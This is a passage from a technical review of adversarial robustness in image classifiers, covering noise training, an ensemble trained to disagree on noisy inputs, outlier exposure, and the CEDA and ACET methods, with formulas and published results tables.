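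Franceschi and colleagues found that the bounds held for VGG-19, a large image classifier, on 200 ImageNet photographs. Their fitted formula implies that the network tolerates uniform noise with a radius about 158 times that of the smallest adversarial perturbation, at a failure rate of 1.5%. It also correctly predicted that VGG-19 would give most images the same label after their colour values were heavily rounded, for example to 3 bits.

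An attacker who searches only a small random set of directions can still find much shorter perturbations than one who draws a single direction at random. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, restrict the attacker to a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. If the decision boundary curves little, the smallest successful perturbation is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the unrestricted one. With 1% of the dimensions, it is only about ten times as long. On four combinations of network and dataset, the measured lengths exceeded the $\sqrt{d/m}$ prediction by 4% to 10% on average.

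The factor of 96 is exact only for the linear model, and real networks are not linear everywhere. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are considerably more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region.

Measurements by Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show where the flat picture breaks down. They proved that if a flat boundary lies at distance $r$ from an image, noise drawn from a Euclidean ball of radius $R$ crosses it with a probability of at most

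$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

They then trained networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found a small adversarial perturbation for about 90% of the test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. Random perturbations up to twice as long as the adversarial one fooled the network at least once on 0.17% of the images. The share rose to 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times.

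If the decision boundary were flat, random noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation would cross it with a probability of at most about one in ten million per sample, so 2,000 samples should find an error for at most one image in 5,000. The noise found errors more often than that, so either the boundaries bend towards the images or the attack missed some closer errors. Large noise is therefore more informative than a flat boundary would suggest, but noise only twice as long as the adversarial perturbation found almost no errors.

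### Recognizing the noise

A linear score can't reliably distinguish noisy images from clean ones, because the noise shifts it up as often as down. A neural network can easily do so by comparing neighbouring pixels, since independent noise makes them differ even in areas that were smooth. The network can therefore take a shortcut by lowering its confidence only when it detects this pixel-to-pixel variation, and remain confident on a smooth adversarial change.

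The following illustrative toy model is adapted from an example in the 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues. Each image has 32 by 32 grey pixels, with a background of 0.5 and one line that is 0.3 brighter. In one class, the line is vertical and 0.01 is added to every pixel. In the other, the line is horizontal and 0.01 is subtracted from every pixel. A person would notice the line, but average brightness also separates the classes perfectly.

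Suppose a model computes the median difference between horizontal neighbours. If it is above 0.01, the model gives each class 50%. Otherwise, it gives 99% to "vertical" when the average brightness is above 0.509 and 99% to "horizontal" when it is below. For an image with a vertical line, the results are:

| Input | Average brightness | Median difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.519 | 0 | Vertical, 99% |
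| With small uniform noise, radius 0.03 | 0.519 | about 0.02 | 50% each |
| Every pixel darkened by 0.03 | 0.489 | 0 | Horizontal, 99% |

This model does almost perfectly in training, with a cross-entropy of 0.01 on clean images and the lowest possible uncertainty loss on practically every noisy image. Yet darkening the image evenly by 0.011, about a third of the permitted change, is enough to cause an undetected error, even though the vertical line is still clearly visible. A model that classified by the line and used the same noise detector would resist this attack but have the same training loss, so minimizing that loss does not favor the line-based model.

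The clearest evidence on whether real networks take this shortcut comes from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which trained classifiers to be uncertain on images outside their classes. When it used noisy copies of images as the outliers, following Hafner and colleagues, the classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and became no better at detecting new kinds of outliers. The new outliers were unfamiliar images, though, not adversarial examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a similar problem with outliers in general, where the features that separate the training data from one set of outliers often fail on another.

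Training on noisy images with correct labels can also fail to make networks robust to other kinds of noise. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make networks robust to uniform noise, or vice versa. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) suggests networks might treat added noise as part of an object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the image.

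The shortcut is dangerous only if smooth changes can fool the network. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) separated perturbations by spatial frequency, where low frequencies are gradual changes across the image and high frequencies are fine detail. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, which leaves an attacker many patterns smoother than pixel noise. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, found that clean and adversarial images differed mainly in the low frequencies. A noise detector might still catch attacks that contain much fine detail, particularly if the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

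### Errors on noise and nearby adversarial examples

There is also an argument that random and adversarial errors are closely linked. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used Gaussian noise, which adds a normally distributed value with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If the decision boundary is flat and the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

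$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, 24 times as far. A classifier that makes occasional mistakes on large noise therefore has adversarial examples close to the clean image, and no strange property of neural networks is necessary to explain them.

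Ford and colleagues compared this formula's predictions with the distances to the nearest errors that PGD could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the two were close for most images. One ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a photograph as a particular breed of dog. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD could target any wrong class, it found an error only 0.024 away. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

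Part of the link holds for any decision boundary. If a classifier gets a share $\mu < 1/2$ of an image's noisy copies wrong, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This distance is measured from a noisy copy, not from the clean image. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) had proved a similar bound for a synthetic dataset, on which a classifier could become much more robust only by making fewer errors on ordinary test data.

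This link gives noise training some support. In the two-dimensional slices that Ford and colleagues drew, the errors found with noise and with PGD belonged to the same connected region. A network trained on noise that reaches this region can learn something about the adversarial examples in it, and training on correctly labeled images with Gaussian noise moderately improved adversarial robustness.

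But the noise has to be large. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017 per pixel value. In one of the slices, PGD found an error at a distance of 0.159 from a CIFAR-10 image. With a flat boundary at that distance, fewer than one in $10^{19}$ copies with this noise would be misclassified, so training would never encounter such an error. For a linear score with equal-sized weights, the radius of the noise would have to be about 41 times that of the smallest successful attack for 1% of the copies to cross the boundary.

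The link is also weaker for a classifier that can reject inputs. The inequality holds for undetected errors too, so if the classifier accepts and misclassifies some noisy copies, many noisy copies must have undetected errors nearby. But the inequality gives only an upper limit on the distance to an undetected error, so making few undetected errors on noise does not imply that the nearest one is far away. The toy model rejects practically every noisy copy and so makes almost no undetected errors on noise, but slightly darkening the image still causes one. Its undetected errors do not fill the whole region beyond a flat boundary, because it rejects the noisy points there.

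Ford and colleagues found an exception in the opposite direction. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small adversarial perturbations but did no better on noise, because its decision boundary did not fit the flat model. Ford and colleagues still recommend testing new defences on noise, since several that only masked their gradients failed to improve accuracy on noisy images. If the test counts only undetected errors, a network trained to reject noise would pass it whether or not the network resists attacks.

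## A direct test with an ensemble trained to disagree on noise

In December 2017, Bagnall and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks to classify clean images correctly and to disagree on noisy copies of them. They hoped the networks would also disagree on adversarial examples, so that a system could reject any input that caused disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble rejected nearly all one-step attacks but only about half of the iterative ones, and it also rejected many images with harmless noise.

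### The loss for a group of networks

For an ensemble of $N$ networks, an image $x$ with label $y$ and a noisy copy $\tilde{x}$, the loss is

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n<m} p_n(\tilde{x}) \cdot p_m(\tilde{x})$$

The first term is the members' average cross-entropy on the clean image. The second measures their agreement on the noisy copy. It multiplies two members' probabilities class by class, adds up the products, and averages these sums over all ten pairs of the five members.

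Take two members, three classes (cat, dog and truck) and a clean image of a cat, to which the members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Their average cross-entropy is $(0.105 + 0.223)/2 = 0.164$. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss depends on their predictions for the noisy copy as follows:

| Member 1 (cat, dog, truck) | Member 2 (cat, dog, truck) | Agreement | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
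| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The loss is lowest when the second member confidently classifies the noisy cat image as a dog. Bagnall and colleagues compare this to negative correlation learning, a 1999 technique that discourages ensemble members from making the same mistakes on clean data. Their own penalty also applies when members agree on the correct label. Bagnall and colleagues concede that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that it makes the members' decision boundaries more diverse.

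The penalty has little effect on members that are already confident. With ten classes, if two members give the same class a probability of 0.99, the derivative of their agreement with respect to one member's top score is only about 0.01. At that confidence, the corresponding derivative is 0.07 for the entropy bonus and 0.89 for the uniform target. Training therefore has to separate the members early or use a large $\lambda$.

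### Rank voting

The system does not use the agreement term to decide which inputs to reject. Instead, each member ranks the classes, giving rank 0 to the most likely, 1 to the next and so on. The system adds up each class's ranks over the five members and takes the smallest sum as the ensemble's disagreement. Here is an invented example, in which the other seven classes rank lower with every member:

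| Class | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Truck | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The disagreement in this example is 3. The system rejects an input if its disagreement exceeds a threshold, which Bagnall and colleagues set to 2 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10, so the example would be rejected on MNIST but accepted on CIFAR-10. They chose the lowest threshold that rarely rejected clean validation images. For an accepted input, the system adds up the members' probabilities and outputs the class with the highest total.

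With five members and ten classes, the disagreement can be at most 22, so a threshold of 5 is fairly lenient. It accepts an input even when all five members prefer different classes, as long as they share a second choice, because that class has a rank sum of 5. If each member were confident in its first choice, their agreement on such an input would be almost zero by the measure used in training.

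### Networks, noise and attacks

Each MNIST member had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. For CIFAR-10, Bagnall and colleagues used a standard convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial. They drew the training noise uniformly from within plus or minus 0.18 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. They chose these ranges on validation images, partly by how well the ensemble detected white-box FGSM, so its FGSM results somewhat overstate its performance.

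FGSM and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps like PGD, used an L-infinity radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The other two attacks search for short perturbations and have no fixed L-infinity limit. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current point, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats this until the predicted class changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) keeps the perturbation's L2 length small while raising the score of a chosen wrong class above all the others by a margin $\kappa$.

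### From detection rates to undetected errors

Bagnall and colleagues report the share of inputs that the ensemble rejected and its accuracy on those it accepted. The last column below, which is not in their paper, is the share accepted multiplied by the error rate on accepted inputs. This gives the undetected errors as a share of all inputs. All rows are for CIFAR-10.

| Input | Attacker | Mean L2 length | Rejected | Accuracy on accepted inputs | Undetected errors |
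|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 0 | 4.6% | 83.9% | 15.4% |
| Harmless noise | None | 0.6 | 39.2% | 83.9% | 9.8% |
| FGSM | White-box | 1.7 | 99.8% | 13.6% | 0.2% |
| Basic iterative | White-box | 1.0 | 48.8% | 2.0% | 50.2% |
| DeepFool | White-box | 0.03 | 42.6% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| C&W | White-box | 2.3 | 68.1% | 6.3% | 29.9% |
| C&W | Black-box | 2.4 | 63.6% | 6.9% | 33.9% |
| C&W | Oblivious | 1.3 | 6.4% | 50.0% | 46.8% |

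The ensemble accepted 51.2% of the basic iterative examples and classified only 2.0% of those correctly, so about half of all attacked images produced an undetected error. Some of these images would have produced one without an attack, since 15.4% of clean images did.

FGSM almost never succeeded. It moves every pixel value by the full 0.03, which makes its perturbations considerably longer than the training noise, with a typical L2 length of 0.96. A network that has learned to recognize noise may treat them as especially strong noise. The basic iterative examples were about as long as the training noise, yet half of them succeeded. This is consistent with the fact that random samples almost never point in the directions that an attack uses.

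The DeepFool result probably has little to do with noise. A perturbation of length 0.03 is about a thirtieth as long as the training noise, so a noise detector could hardly detect it. DeepFool stops just beyond a decision boundary, where the members of any ensemble are likely to disagree, so an ensemble without noise training might have rejected many of the same images.

On MNIST, the ensemble rejected at least 98.9% of FGSM and basic iterative examples, both white-box and black-box. The training noise was larger than the attack perturbations, and most of an MNIST image is plain black, which should make small changes easy to spot. White-box DeepFool still caused undetected errors on 13.8% of the images, and oblivious C&W on 17.0%.

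### False alarms on harmless noise

The ensemble rejected 39.2% of CIFAR-10 images with harmless noise. The test used noise with a range of 0.02, a third smaller than in training, because larger noise caused many misclassifications and Bagnall and colleagues no longer considered it harmless. On MNIST, the ensemble rejected 30.4% of images with a noise range of 0.1, also below the 0.18 used in training.

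A camera that produces slightly grainy pictures could therefore trigger many false alarms. The rejection rate for harmless noise is also not far below the 48.8% for the basic iterative attack, so a rejection does little to distinguish an attack from a poor sensor. One benefit was that undetected errors were less common on noisy CIFAR-10 images (9.8%) than on clean ones (15.4%).

Although the ensemble was trained to disagree on noise, it accepted 60.8% of the noisy CIFAR-10 images. Bagnall and colleagues do not report its rejection rate at the training range of 0.03, so it is unclear whether the ensemble learned to disagree on its training noise but failed to extend this to attacks, or never fully learned the training task.

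### The oblivious attacker's success

The most surprising result came from the oblivious C&W attack. The ensemble rejected only 6.4% of the attack's examples on CIFAR-10, hardly more than the 4.6% of clean images it rejected. About half of the accepted examples did not fool the ensemble, but the rest caused undetected errors on 46.8% of the images. The white-box version caused undetected errors on only 29.9%, even though its perturbations were longer.

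A white-box attacker can always use the oblivious attack, so the white-box attack tested must have been far from the best available. A likely reason is that it targeted the wrong quantity. For DeepFool and C&W, Bagnall and colleagues summed the members' raw scores, expecting a high total for a wrong class to make the members agree. But the ensemble chooses its answer by summing probabilities and decides whether to reject by summing ranks.

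One member can dominate a sum of raw scores. Suppose one network gives "dog" a score of 40, the other four each give "cat" a score of 5, and all other scores are 0. The total is 40 for dog and 20 for cat, so the attack appears to have succeeded. Yet cat is still the top class in four of the five networks, and it also has the highest summed probability. The MNIST results support this explanation, since after the white-box C&W attack the ensemble rejected 97.7% of the images and classified 95.7% of the rest correctly.

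The oblivious attack did not have this problem, because it had to fool an ordinary network by a clear margin. The five members shared an architecture and a training set, and they had been trained to disagree only at random points, so an example that transferred to one could easily fool the others in the same way.

A larger margin made the oblivious attack much stronger. With $\kappa = 250$, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 9.6% and it rejected only 7.0% of the examples, so it misclassified and accepted at least 83% of the attacked images. The perturbations had a mean L2 length of 3.3, which Bagnall and colleagues consider very high. That is longer than any perturbation that fits inside the L-infinity balls in their tests, where the maximum L2 length is 2.8 on MNIST and 1.66 on CIFAR-10. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks inside those balls, but it shows that the ensemble can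 accept images with large perturbations even when the attacker doesn't try to avoid detection.

### Attacking both terms of the loss

Bagnall and colleagues also tried an attack that takes account of the defence. They used FGSM and the basic iterative method to increase both terms of the training loss at once. Raising the cross-entropy leads to wrong answers, and raising the agreement should stop the ensemble from rejecting them. The white-box basic iterative attack on CIFAR-10 gave the following results, again with undetected errors calculated from the other two columns:

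| Weight on agreement | Rejected | Accuracy on accepted inputs | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 2.0% | 50.2% |
| 0.27 | 27.1% | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 59.4% | 37.4% |

When the attack gave the agreement term a weight of 0.27, the ensemble rejected far fewer examples, which Bagnall and colleagues saw as a greater success for the attacker. But the ensemble also classified more examples correctly, and the number of undetected errors was almost the same as when the attack ignored the agreement term. With a weight of 1, the attack evaded rejection most of the time but fooled the ensemble less often.

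The agreement term rewards any consensus, including one on the correct label. The members usually agree on the correct label to begin with, so raising their agreement can make them classify the image correctly again. Rewarding agreement on one wrong class would avoid this conflict. An attacker could also try several weights on each image and keep any example that causes an undetected error, which would produce at least as many such errors as the best single weight. An informed attacker could therefore achieve a rate of at least 50%, and possibly much higher.

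FGSM still failed when it targeted both terms. With weights of 0.27 and 1, the ensemble rejected at least 99.1% of the CIFAR-10 examples FGSM produced, so only multi-step attacks expose the defence's weakness.

### The missing comparisons

Measuring how much the noise contributed would require training the same five networks without the agreement term, a test Bagnall and colleagues do not report. They give DeepFool results for an undefended classifier, whose accuracy fell to 12.02% on CIFAR-10 and 1.32% on MNIST, but these do not separate the effect of noise training from that of having five networks and the option to reject.

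They did not train the same ensemble to disagree on adversarial examples either, although they planned to add adversarial training in future work. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether random noise is a poor substitute for attacks or whether small networks with this loss would have done badly even if trained on adversarial examples.

The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, from the same year, is a rough point of comparison. It classified about 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, at a slightly larger radius. It had no reject option, so the other 54% were undetected errors. The ensemble had a similar share of undetected errors under the basic iterative attack, 50.2%, but it accepted and correctly classified only 1% of the images. The adversarially trained network also faced stronger attacks, although it was much larger.

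Bui, Le and colleagues (2020) came closer to running the missing experiment in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*. They trained CIFAR-10 ensembles on 10-step PGD examples at radius 8/255. In the version intended for detection, each member learned the correct label for adversarial examples built against itself. It learned to give high-entropy predictions on examples built against another member, with the greatest weight on those it would otherwise misclassify.

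The resulting ensemble separated clean from attacked images well, even when the attack was very weak. At an attack radius of 1/255, a randomly chosen attacked image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen clean one 93.4% of the time. With two small convolutional networks, the detection version classified 86.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.0% for an ensemble with ordinary adversarial training.

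These figures don't show whether noise would have worked as well, because Bui and colleagues did not train a version on random noise, and their networks and uncertainty measure differ from those in the 2017 experiment. Their detection tests also used attacks that tried to change the answer without lowering the entropy. They separately measured how attacks transfer between members and concluded that an ensemble cannot withstand white-box attacks unless each member can withstand direct attacks on its own. Noise training gives the members of the 2017 ensemble no obvious protection against direct attacks.

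### Later ensembles

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) penalized ensembles whose members had similar loss gradients, so that a perturbation that raised one member's loss would be less likely to raise the others'. They trained on clean and noisy images with the correct labels, using the noise only to cover the area around each image.

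For five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the most successful black-box attack rose from 8.8% to 35.0% at radius 0.03, but only from 2.8% to 5.6% at radius 0.09. Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.4%. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test white-box attacks. They suggested that a version of their penalty could detect attacks as Bagnall and colleagues had proposed, but left this for future work.

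Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, trained networks to disagree on points drawn evenly from the entire input space, most of them far from any real example. The networks predicted numbers, and the training rewarded a wide spread in their predictions at these random points. They studied unfamiliar data and did not test any attacks. In a one-dimensional problem, even 120 ordinary networks agreed too closely in a region without training data, whereas four networks trained with the reward for disagreement showed appropriate uncertainty there.

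In another test, four networks learned to estimate men's ages from 2,000 photographs and then had to handle the oldest 10% of people, whom the training set excluded. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on these people, which is lower when the predicted distributions fit the true ages better:

| Where training rewards disagreement | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary ensemble) | 1.31 |
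| Training images | 1.26 |
| Random points | 1.13 |
| Random points moved by one gradient step | 1.15 |

The gradient step moved each random point to where the members agreed more, much as an attacker would, but it did not improve the result here. The differences between these methods are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.25). On nine smaller datasets, though, the version with the gradient step had the best average rank.

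Jain and colleagues justify their choice of random points with a theorem. Of all the distributions one could train on, the uniform distribution has the smallest worst-case KL divergence from whatever distribution the unfamiliar inputs might follow. This guarantee offers little protection against an attacker, who can produce the worst case by always choosing the same input. With $M$ possible inputs, the divergence is then $\ln M$, which for CIFAR-10 images is $3072 \times \ln 256$, or about 17,000. Training on uniform noise would practically never sample the attacker's input.

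Other ensembles are trained to be diverse without random inputs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced ADP, which trains ensemble members to differ in the probabilities they give to classes other than the top one, and also used this diversity to detect attacks. ADP did poorly at classifying attacked images correctly. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2021) measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 93.4% on clean images and 2.5% under PGD at radius 0.04. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) found it slightly worse than an undefended network against adaptive black-box attacks. These tests did not let the ensemble reject inputs, but they show that diverse predictions on ordinary images do not necessarily make an ensemble robust.

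Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2017 experiment, a later attack on that ensemble, or a test of small uniform noise with an uncertainty target in a single network. Recent work on uncertainty under attack generally trains on adversarial examples instead. For example, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that attacks lowered the entropy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on most of 16 datasets, so its wrong answers looked more certain than its answers on clean images. The paper addressed this by training CLIP on 10-step PGD examples. *USAD* (2026) uses small random noise, but only after training. It adds noise to a suspicious input and measures how much the classifier's internal features vary.

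## Training on noise images and other outliers

A photograph of a cat with small uniform noise is still recognizably a cat, so a model trained to be uncertain about it stops giving a correct answer. Uncertainty is the right output for outliers, which are inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as noise images and photographs of other things. Outliers also lie much further from the training data than slightly noisy photographs do. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.03 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of 0.96, whereas an image of uniformly random pixels is typically at least 16 away from any given photograph.

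### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on its usual labelled images and on a separate collection of outliers $x'$ at the same time. For $K$ classes, the training program minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(i \mid x')\Big]$$

The second term is the uniform-target loss, applied to outliers instead of noisy copies.

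*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* fine-tuned trained classifiers for ten epochs with $\lambda = 0.5$, a weight small enough to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. For CIFAR-10, the training outliers were small photographs from the web, and the test outliers were other kinds of images, such as textures and house numbers. To detect 95% of the test outliers, the original network had to reject 34.9% of clean images, and the fine-tuned network only 9.5%. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random clean image gets higher confidence than a random outlier, would be 0.5 for guessing. It rose from 0.893 to 0.978.

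Real photographs worked better than artificial outliers. In a separate comparison, training with outliers from an image generator gave an AUROC of 0.896, and training with photographs gave 0.972. Noisy copies of the training images had not helped. Variety mattered more than quantity. Using 50,000 photographs worked almost as well as using the full collection, but a CIFAR-10 classifier benefited when its outliers came from 30 classes instead of ten.

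This training can make a model less accurate on unusual images of familiar things. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested CIFAR-10 networks on images that looked different from the training data but still belonged to its classes. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10%.

The uniform target also discards information about which classes an outlier resembles. A pickup truck, for example, looks more like a truck than like a frog. *AOE* (2026) replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the model's own prediction, obtained by dividing the scores by a learned temperature before the softmax. If a network with ten classes gives "truck" a score of 4 and every other class 0, its confidence in "truck" is 86%. At a temperature of 4, the target becomes 23% for "truck" and 8.5% for each of the others, which is closer to uniform but still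 highest for "truck". The paper's theoretical analysis indicates that using such resemblances can improve detection.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Most neural networks do not have low confidence on outliers by default. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks become almost certain of some class when an input is moved far enough in nearly any direction.

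A ReLU network replaces negative internal values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its other operations are linear or nearly linear, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

The proof follows an input $x$ as one multiplies it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the straight path $\alpha x$ cannot leave a region and later return to it. With only finitely many regions, the path must eventually stay in one of them for good. There, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. If $k^*$ is the class whose score rises fastest, its probability is

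$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\,\alpha \langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x\rangle$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows and the probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, so ties for the fastest-rising score occur only in exceptional directions.

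Suppose one of ten scores exceeds each of the others by $0.2\alpha$. The confidence is then 12% at $\alpha = 1$, 45% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.96% at $\alpha = 50$. Rejecting low-confidence inputs cannot catch the points at large $\alpha$, and dividing all scores by a fixed temperature only raises the $\alpha$ at which confidence becomes high.

The theorem does not directly cover valid images, because pixel values have a limited range, but Hein and colleagues found the same problem in valid images. They multiplied uniform random images by a growing factor until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the results back to the valid range, the network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them.

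### Noise images and the worst points near them

Hein and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images. Half of the noise images start as uniform random pixels, and the other half as training images with shuffled pixels. CEDA blurs them all to add smoother patterns, then stretches their contrast to the full range. The loss on a noise image is the logarithm of the network's confidence, which is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability.

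The second remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), uses the same noise images but first searches around each one for the point where the network is most confident:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_{k}\, \log p_\theta(k \mid u)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is a noise image and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. The search takes 40 PGD steps, so ACET needs about 21 gradient passes per image in the batch, whereas CEDA needs one. Neither method perturbs the labelled images.

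The table gives mean confidence on CIFAR-10. The attack on noise images used 200 steps within radius 0.3, and the attack on test images used 80 steps within radius 0.1.

| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise images | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarially altered noise images | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples of test images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

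CEDA lowered confidence on noise images to the minimum possible with ten classes, but an attacker could raise it to 0.985 by altering the images. CEDA did not change confidence on adversarial examples of real images. ACET also lowered confidence on those examples, although its training included no attacks on real images. Neither method reduced clean accuracy.

The two methods use the same noise images, loss and training schedule, so the improvement on adversarial examples likely comes from the search for worst cases. CEDA, which trains on noise without that search, still lowered confidence on some other inputs. Its mean confidence on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, fell from 0.800 to 0.327. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like those in CIFAR-10, it barely changed, from 0.764 to 0.761.

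The other datasets show a similar pattern for adversarial examples, with MNIST as a partial exception. The attack radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the rest.

| Dataset | Confidence, ordinary | CEDA | ACET | AUROC, ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.854 | 0.358 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |
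| CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.863 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.267 |

On MNIST, CEDA achieved more than half of ACET's gain in AUROC, although mean confidence hardly fell. On the three datasets of colour photographs, it achieved almost none of ACET's gain.

ACET's AUROC of 0.512 on CIFAR-10 is little better than guessing, despite the large drop in mean confidence. A threshold that accepts 95% of clean images would also accept 59.0% of the adversarial examples. Together, these figures imply that the accepted adversarial examples have higher confidence than a random clean image about four times out of five. ACET therefore made the network very unsure of only some adversarial examples. On SVHN, the equivalent threshold would accept 27.9% of the adversarial examples. These shares are upper limits on undetected errors, since the network may have classified some of the accepted examples correctly.

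CEDA's failure does not prove that training on small uniform noise would fail too. CEDA's noise images lie far from any photograph, whereas adding small uniform noise to real images produces images close to the ones an attacker starts from. The attack radius of 0.1 is also about three times the usual 8/255, and the highest confidence within the smaller radius could be lower. Still, CEDA had an easier task than a model trained to be uncertain on noisy copies of real images, because its noise images had no correct label to conflict with the uncertainty target. Its low confidence did not extend even to altered versions of those noise images.

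### Does the search also help with photographs?

In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) made a similar comparison with photographs as outliers. They used the uniform-target loss in ACET because they found the original loss harder to optimize. At 99% confidence, the uniform target pushes the top score down almost 90 times as strongly as the original loss does.

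They measured accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 radius of 0.5 and no option to reject:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 0.3% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 97.8% | 28.8% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.4% | 94.4% | 68.1% |
| ACET and adversarial training | 91.1% | 73.3% | 94.3% | 68.4% |

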